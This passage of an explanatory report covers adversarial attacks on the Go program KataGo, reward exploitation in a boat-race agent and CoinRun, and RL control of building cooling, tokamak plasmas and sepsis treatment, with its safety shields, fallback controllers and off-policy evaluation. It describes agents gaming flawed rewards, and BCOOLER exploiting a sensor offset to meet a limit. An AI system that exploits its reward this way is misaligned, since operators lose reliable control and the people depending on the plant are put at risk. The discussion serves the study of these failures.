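KataGo's developer offers a plausible explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the board*, a summary of the defence study. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points each side has left, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Rings rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. The two-stone mistake has a similar cause, because the rule against repetition almost never matters. The network's estimates in these positions did not change when the developer changed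 the rule.

### From games to deployed systems

The agents and adversaries in these experiments could try almost anything without causing real harm. The boat could crash repeatedly while the agent explored, and Wang's adversary could lose thousands of games to an opponent that never changed. Operators of a power station or hospital would not allow this, so a system that learns there is less likely to find a strange way to score points. In a simulator, though, the system can again explore freely. If the reward has a flaw like the one the boat exploited in the lagoon, the agent may find it in the simulator and carry the behaviour into the real system, unless engineers have limited what a learned controller can do.

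Of these demonstrations, CoinRun applies most directly to real systems, because the agent failed when one regular feature of the training levels changed, without an attacker or unusual exploration during deployment. For example, a dispatch policy trained in a simulated region where most calls come from the north could learn to keep ambulances in the north rather than near likely callers. It would perform well until the population moved. Real training data usually vary more than CoinRun levels, which may prevent some of these failures. But designers have to guess which features need to vary, while the CoinRun researchers knew because they planned to move the coin.

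The KataGo results matter most where someone gains from making a system fail and can keep trying. A person who submits false bills to Medicare, for example, could vary them and see which ones get paid. But this person is in a much weaker position than KataGo's attackers, being unable to run the fraud models privately and risking prosecution with each attempt. The agency can also change its models between attempts. Weather and equipment faults are not chosen to exploit a controller's weakest point, so a high loss rate against a trained adversary is poor evidence of how often a cooling system would fail in normal use.

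Tseng's team argues that it should be unusually easy to build a robust system for Go. KataGo is far better than people, its opponent has few possible moves, and the researchers knew which attack to stop. If defences fail under these conditions, they may well fail in more complicated settings. But a Go program has to answer every move by itself, while engineers can design a deployed system to, for example, hand unfamiliar cases to a person or switch to a simple backup. Wang's team also acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

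### Are these ordinary bugs?

A sceptical engineer could argue that these were ordinary software bugs, which testers found and developers fixed, and that no special theory of AI risk is needed to explain why a program did what its score rewarded. A better reward would have stopped the boat from circling, placing the coin at random in a few training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent, and one extra rule completely blocked the passing attack on KataGo.

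This is mostly right for the boat race, where anyone who watched the agent for a minute could see the problem. The fix for CoinRun is just as simple once somebody has noticed the failure, but the failure doesn't show up on the usual test levels. Ordinary bugs can also stay hidden, as the deadlock on Deep Space 1 did, and they can be just as dangerous.

The ring attack is harder to dismiss in this way. The standard fix for the Deep Space 1 deadlock permanently prevents that error at that point in the code. KataGo had no faulty line to correct. Its developer added many examples of the ring attack to the training data, but the program still lost to variants that human players find no harder to handle than the original.

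Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computing needed to find those attacks. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The team suggests generating varied attacks with less computing, training against many different opponents, and developing programs that keep learning while an attacker probes them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a search method that needs less computing, called MADRID, which looks for many different situations in which an agent does badly and does not have to train an adversary first.

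## Reinforcement learning in physical plant: cooling systems and fusion reactors

Reinforcement learning has controlled the cooling of large buildings and the plasma inside experimental fusion reactors. A program that tried settings at random could overheat servers or damage a reactor's walls, so engineers have to restrict its exploration. In the building trials described below, the program learned on the real plant but could choose only settings that met a long list of limits. The fusion controllers explored in a simulation, and their policies stayed fixed once they ran on the reactor.

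### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre staff could accept or reject. DeepMind claimed that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies gave the system direct control.

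Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety limits. A local control system checked the choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Staff could switch back to the conventional rules at any time.

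Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and around 30% below it nine months later. These are company figures, not backed by a published trial. Each averages the previous twelve months, which evens out seasonal differences, but a comparison with the past cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes, such as new equipment. The 30% saving under direct control, compared with 40% under recommendations, does not show that direct control worked less well, because the two baselines may differ and the engineers deliberately kept the new system within a narrower operating range.

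It is also unclear whether the system used RL. A program that predicts energy use and picks the best option could be ordinary predictive control. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed case. It does count a later trial, and the paper on that trial describes its algorithm as similar to Google's.

### The trial in commercial buildings

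*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. One was on a university campus and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools the water circulated through the buildings. A conventional controller followed fixed rules about which machines to run and at what settings.

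The RL system, BCOOLER, received 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Its reward was the energy used in those five minutes, with a minus sign. It chose the settings in four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 other quantities that had limits, such as the temperature of the water supply.
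3. It discarded every combination that it predicted would break a limit.
4. In 95% of cases, it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In the other 5% it explored, favouring promising combinations on which the networks disagreed.

The team retrained the networks every day. It had no accurate simulator, and its only data at first were records from the conventional controller, whose rules had kept many settings constant. The networks learned to predict energy use from the other measurements and often did not use the settings at all. Their prediction errors were still low, so the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the fault. The team found it by testing the networks against relationships that engineers already knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low.

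Choosing the networks' inputs more carefully helped, but some relationships were still missing. The team therefore discarded the old records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although there were about ten times as many old records.

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional controller for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controller's rules before the trial. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low demand, and the trials took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so savings could be smaller in a hot summer.

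One of BCOOLER's improvements shows how much its safety depended on the sensors. The water supply had to stay at or below 45°F. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This saved energy, but it would have made the water too warm if the main sensor had been the faulty one.

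### Magnetic control on TCV

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for fusion research. Operators often stretch the plasma vertically to help it keep its heat, but a stretched plasma tends to drift up or down and needs constant correction. Conventional control uses several separate feedback controllers, which engineers have to redesign for each new plasma shape.

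Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network on the Swiss tokamak TCV (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*). The network used about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements to set the voltages for 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Training took one to three days with 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel.

The reward combined scores between 0 and 1 for how closely the plasma matched targets for properties such as position, shape and electric current. Breaking an operating limit ended the simulation with a large penalty. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network, which the team had not adjusted after training. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 cm for the shape, well within the team's targets of 5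 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other tests included a strongly stretched plasma and two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

The paper presents six such demonstrations, plus a repeat of one without extra heating. It does not report how many discharges (experimental runs) the team carried out or how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that RL still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control. They worked to improve its accuracy, reduce its persistent small errors and shorten its training time, and tested the improved controllers on TCV.

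### When the simulator and the machine differ

To make the policy work outside the simulator, Degrave's team varied uncertain properties of the plasma between simulated runs, without giving the network their values, and added realistic noise and delays to the measurements. The team also ended any simulation that entered conditions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate. The real power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the team penalized currents near zero, which trained the network to cross that region with a higher voltage.

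These methods cover only differences that engineers have thought of. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, in which a controller ran with more heating than in its reference case. The controller kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher, and the controller produced 15% less total coil current. The team then trained new controllers on measured temperature and density profiles, varying the scale of the profiles between simulated runs. The new controllers kept the plasma's shape to within about 1.5 cm, even when the heating changed.

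### Avoiding tearing instability on DIII-D

In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. This can lead to a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that releases a large amount of energy. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage parts of ITER, the much larger reactor under construction.

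Physics simulations of the instability are too slow for real-time control, so Seo's team trained a neural network on past experiments. It predicts the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, along with a "tearability" between 0 and 1, which indicates how likely an instability is. This network served as the training environment for an RL controller, which adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. The reward was

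$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *β_N* is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, *T* is the predicted tearability and *k* is a threshold the team chose. Suppose more heating would raise the pressure from 2.0 to 2.3 and the tearability from 0.4 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward would fall from 2.0 to −0.1, so the controller should not add the heating. With a threshold of 0.7, the reward would rise to 2.3.

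The paper describes four discharges under RL control in detail:

| Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Disrupted after an instability at 5.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | Reached the planned end |
| 0.7 | Reached the planned end, with high tearability in the later part |
| Not stated; radio-frequency heating added | Disrupted after a loss of plasma current that the team attributes to a cause outside the RL controller |

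The most cautious setting failed because training had not included the minimum beam power that operators set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. The prediction network predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the power, but the power was already at the minimum. A cautious controller reduces power often, so it was more likely to reach this limit.

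All but one of the session's earlier discharges had disrupted. That comparison is biased towards the RL controller, because the earlier group includes discharges in which the instability started before the controller was due to take over. The controller kept tearability below 0.5, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from the same kind of prediction that the controller had learned to keep low. Whether the plasma disrupted is better evidence, but there were very few discharges. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

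### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a framework that lets several learned predictors and controllers work together. The paper's experiments included an RL controller and a separate system for predicting and controlling tearing instabilities. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports that researchers tested PACMAN in five experiments and that one cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds.

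*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise control on the TCV tokamak using a neural-network controller that is an alternative to RL, though the controller is not yet in routine operation.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to carry a plasma through its start-up phase in the Chinese tokamak EAST, so far only in simulation. The plasma starts out touching the inner wall and has to detach from it. The controller detached the plasma in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and kept it detached until the end in 58%. In the third of scenarios with the highest target currents, it kept the plasma detached until the end in only 28%, though some of those targets may be physically impossible.

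Their reward gives the most weight to whichever target the controller is meeting worst:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-5 r_k}}{\sum_j e^{-5 r_j}}$$

With scores *r* of 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape, the reward is 0.33, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. Raising the shape score to 0.4 increases the reward to 0.44, but raising the current score to 1.0 instead lowers it slightly, to 0.32. The controller therefore cannot make up for a bad shape with a near-perfect current. It could still score well by never attempting to detach the plasma, so the team added a bonus for detaching it. Around the moment of detachment, the controller trained with this bonus stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified.

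### The constrained MDP

A reward that subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour requires someone to decide how large the penalty should be. A constrained MDP sets a limit instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The cost *c* could be the number of minutes the cooling water is too warm, and *d* would then be the permitted total. A common method gives the program the reward *r* − *λc* and adjusts *λ* during training, raising it when the expected cost is above *d* and lowering it when the expected cost is below *d*.

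A policy that satisfies the constraint keeps the average cost within the limit if the plant behaves like the model used to calculate that average. The policy can still exceed the limit during training. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If we ignore discounting, a limit of one minute of overheating a day permits 100 minutes every hundredth day, which could be far worse for a server room than one minute every day.

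Luo and colleagues applied their limits at each step instead of to an average. They could guarantee the limits on settings, because the software could check each setting before sending it. The limits on temperatures and other measurements held only if the networks' predictions were right. In the live trial, BCOOLER broke these measurement limits about as often as the conventional controller did, in some cases because the limits were too strict for either to meet.

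### The shield

A shield is a separate program that checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{policy}} & \text{if } a_t^{\text{policy}} \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t) \\ a_t^{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action is in the safe set *A*_safe if every state that could follow is safe and has at least one safe action available. If the plant starts in such a state and the backup action is also in the safe set, the plant stays safe whatever the policy proposes, even while it is still learning. This guarantee holds only if the plant model includes everything the plant might do.

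BCOOLER's third step works much like a shield but uses learned predictions. It keeps a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the ten networks is within the limit. With a limit of 45°F, a prediction of 44.2°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F but not if it is 1°F. Even if this spread matched the true uncertainty and errors followed a normal distribution, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The spread may also be too small, because ten networks trained on the same data can make similar errors.

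A shield also has to predict far enough ahead. BCOOLER's chillers could switch on and off at most once every two hours, to prevent wear. Switching one off could look safe over the next 15 minutes but leave the building short of cooling an hour later. The team therefore used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers.

Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* reports that PACMAN enforces safety limits whatever its models recommend. The minimum beam power in Seo's experiment shows that training should also include such limits, because a policy trained without them may rely on an action it will not be allowed to take.

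### The fallback controller

Engineers can let a conventional controller take over completely instead of correcting single actions. In the building trials, this happened automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted combination of settings, as sometimes happened when limits conflicted. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off, and an operator then had to re-enable it by hand.

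A fallback makes the plant as safe as the conventional controller can make it from the state in which it takes over. This method does not need a model of the plant to choose actions, but engineers have to know which states the conventional controller can recover from, and the switch has to happen before the plant leaves those states.

That is much easier in a building than in a tokamak. Water temperatures usually change over minutes. In the most strongly stretched plasma on TCV, the vertical instability grew at about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement of 1 mm would reach about 67 mm in 3 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system for machines that cannot tolerate disruptions.

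### Recorded harm

None of these accounts of real plants reports an injury or damaged equipment. The most serious failures they describe are the disruptions on DIII-D, a research machine on which disruptions also occur under conventional control.

This is weak evidence of safety because the accounts disclose little about failures. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not say how often any of them was triggered. Luo and colleagues describe reasons for returning to the conventional controller but do not say how often this happened. The Perseverance planner team, by contrast, published the number of plans, scheduler runs and anomalies during the mission. Comparable figures for a cooling system would include its hours under AI control, the number of times control was taken back from the AI, and the reason each time.

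## Sepsis: a warning score and a learned treatment policy

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the patient may die. The Epic Sepsis Model is a narrow predictive system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it. The AI Clinician is a research system that used reinforcement learning to learn which doses of two treatments to recommend. Its developers say it is far from ready for use with patients.

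### Why the onset is hard to label

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality of over 40% in septic shock, when fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

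Researchers have to work out from hospital records when sepsis began, because no instrument detects its onset. Under the current international definition, Sepsis-3, sepsis requires both a suspected infection and evidence of failing organs. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected if staff ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes.

The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did. Suppose an infection starts to damage a patient's kidneys at 2 a.m., but nobody suspects it until 8 a.m. If the doctor then orders a culture and antibiotics, the patient counts as a sepsis case. The same patient would count as not having had sepsis if nobody ever suspected the infection. This proxy label leaves out the patients who most needed a warning.

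### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems released the sepsis model in 2018 as a tool within its electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic developed the model with data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

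Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83.

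Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, this means roughly:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

(Some totals differ by one because of rounding.)

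The 22 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but about 5 of these patients. Staff would have to look into about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have speeded up. So many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to every alert, including the correct ones.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But at a higher threshold, the model would miss more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it missed at Michigan. With an AUC of 0.63, no threshold gives both few false alarms and few missed cases.

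Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. These codes can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but they are a poor guide to when it began, which an early warning has to predict.

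### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A later study found that the model's accuracy was no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Suppose a patient scores 4 at noon. At 1 p.m., a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and at 1:15 the score rises to 7. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. A test that counts every score before 3 p.m. will record a correct warning almost two hours ahead, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

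Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 in external tests of the first version.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis warning score in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

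Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including patients seen only in the emergency department. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The published rates imply roughly these numbers per 1,000 encounters:

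| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site. This largely answers the criticism that the model only repeats doctors' suspicions.

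The thresholds in the table show why each hospital has to test the model itself. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Michigan also had the highest share of cases for which the model gave no usable warning. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without one. The study excluded these patients. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught in advance from 60% to about 42%.

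False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. The share of patients labelled with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But the old version also sent alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the share would be without any alerts.

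### Do the alerts save lives?

Accuracy alone does not show that patients benefit, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths. When hospitals deployed another warning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), researchers found that patients had lower mortality when staff responded promptly to the alert.

The prompt responses may have saved lives, but the two groups of patients may also have differed from the start. Take an invented case in which the speed of response makes no difference at all. Of 200 patients with alerts, 100 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of dying. The other 100 have several illnesses that hide the sepsis, and their risk is 20%. Staff respond promptly to 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the others:

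- Among the 120 patients with a prompt response, 8 + 8 = 16 die, or 13%.
- Among the 80 with a late response, 2 + 12 = 14 die, or 18%.

This is called confounding, because how obvious the symptoms are affects both the response and the risk of death. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for a nurse's impression that nobody wrote down. Confounding can also hide a real benefit, for example if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die.

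A trial that randomly assigned alerts to patients or wards would avoid this problem. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, so such a trial is feasible.

### The AI Clinician

A treatment policy is harder to check than a warning score. A hospital can run a warning score without showing the results to clinicians and count how many of its predictions come true, but it can't observe what an untried dose would have done.

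Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, faced this problem because they used offline RL. They trained the AI Clinician on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and described treatment as an MDP:

- **States:** The program divided each patient's record, up to 72 hours long, into four-hour steps. It sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Two further states stood for death and discharge.
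- **Actions:** Each step had five possible dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward:** The program received +100 at the end if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
- **Transition probabilities:** The team counted how often each action led from one state to another and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

Policy iteration then found the best action for each state. The team repeated the process with 500 different groupings of the patient data and kept the policy that performed best by a cautious estimate. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was unavailable.

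The policy recommended less fluid than doctors had given, and it recommended vasopressors more often, 30% of the time instead of 17%. Its estimated value on the reward scale was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Estimating how well one policy would do from records of another is called off-policy evaluation. Komorowski's team used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic weight of a record as

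$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

For each step *t*, the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that a doctor would. A record's weight is the product of these fractions over all its steps.

Suppose treatment involves two decisions, and at each one doctors give an early vasopressor 20% of the time. The new policy always gives it. A record in which the doctor gave it both times has a weight of (1/0.2)² = 25, and every other record has a weight of 0. Out of 100 records, about four will match the new policy. If three of those four patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 25 × 3 / 100 = 75%. One more death among the four would lower it to 50%.

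The basic method can even produce impossible estimates. If six records happened to match and five of those patients survived, it would estimate survival at 125%. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski's team used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, and would give 83% in this example. Its estimates are more stable but can be biased when few records match.

Matches become very rare as the number of decisions grows. A 72-hour record contains 18 four-hour steps. If doctors independently chose the recommended combination half the time, only about one record in 262,000 would match at all 18 steps, and the test set has less than a third that many admissions. To avoid discarding nearly every record, the team evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. Records with mismatches then still count, but very little. If the remaining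 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, each of them is about 2,400 times less likely under the softened policy than the recommended one.

A common measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example with two decisions, four weights of 25 give an effective sample size of 4, although there are 100 records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of learned policies for stroke treatment, reports a larger drop in real data. Its evaluation covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was about 94, or 0.2% of the patients. A commonly recommended minimum is 10%.

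### How plausible is the result?

Gottesman and colleagues also give a rough formula for converting a policy's value into a mortality rate *m*, with *T* as the number of steps in a typical record:

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\big[100\,(1-m) - 100\,m\big]$$

The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99, and records in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. With these numbers, the formula gives a value of about 58 for the doctors, close to the published 56.9. By the same formula, the AI Clinician's value of 84.5 would mean that about 1% of patients died.

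Such a large drop from changing two treatments is hard to believe. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed. The calculation assumes records of equal length, so part of the high value could come from giving more weight to short stays. If so, the two values would describe different kinds of patients, and their difference would not measure the policy's benefit.

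The lower mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence. Doctors may have departed furthest from the usual doses for the sickest patients. The comparison averaged each patient's doses, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as having received the recommended amount.

### Criticisms and replies

The paper by Gottesman's group appeared some months before the AI Clinician was published, and three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it. It reports experiments with similar policies, trained on records from the same Boston hospital. In one, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program estimated that a treatment doctors rarely tried might be better.

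Severity is a confounder because sicker patients receive more treatment and are also more likely to die. If the states do not fully capture how ill patients are, treatment can look harmful. Komorowski's team reduced the risk of extreme recommendations by excluding rarely seen transitions. This prevents the policy from choosing treatments doctors almost never gave, but it does not correct for unrecorded differences between patients who received common treatments.

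The researchers' recommendations also depended heavily on how the program grouped the patients. When they repeated the grouping with 100 groups and a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor would have little reason to trust a recommended dose that changes with the random start. These figures come from simpler policies than the AI Clinician, which used 750 groups, so they do not measure its stability.

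Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, finding that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that only the healthiest patients receive no treatment, so the no-treatment policy is evaluated on those patients alone. They argued that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

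The reply explains the odd result but also concedes that the method can give a policy a high score because of which patients match it. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors, which rules out a simple preference for untreated patients, but the patients who matched its advice may still have been healthier in some other way.

Komorowski's team also defended the system with new figures:

- In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. This shows that most single recommendations had some precedent. But if only 5% of doctors chose the recommended action at each step, three matches in a row would occur in one case in 8,000.
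- In 2.5 million simulated patient histories, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The simulation followed the doctors' policy, however, so it provides little evidence about what would happen under a different one.

Jeter's group also objected that the AI Clinician ignored short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. The reply to this objection is stronger, because it cites trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. Rewarding better blood pressure would therefore risk reward misspecification. But a reward that comes only at the end makes evaluation harder, because it doesn't show which earlier decisions helped.

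Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use. The developers wrote that it could have learned some incorrect decisions and needed prospective testing on new patients. Later studies examined how clinicians respond to its advice. For example, in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, clinicians saw its suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments can show whether doctors would follow the advice, but not whether following it would help patients.

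### The vasopressin study of 2025

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients with septic shock. These patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and doctors disagree about when to add the second. Each hour, the program had only two choices, to start vasopressin or not. Its reward combined survival in hospital with short-term measures such as blood pressure.

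The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors did so in 31%, and it would usually have done so when the patient was on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the policy recommended. If 41% of patients would otherwise have died, odds 19% lower mean that about 36% would.

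This is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician, because a yes-or-no decision produces more matches than 25 dose combinations and the result was similar across the outside datasets. But at least 56% of the test patients never received vasopressin even though the policy would have started it, so their records cannot show how the drug would have affected them.

Confounding is also still possible, because the data did not include, for example, how quickly doctors had dealt with the source of the infection. The team checked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. A rough calculation from the published odds suggests that a factor that made both death and a departure from the policy about 1.5 times as likely would be enough.

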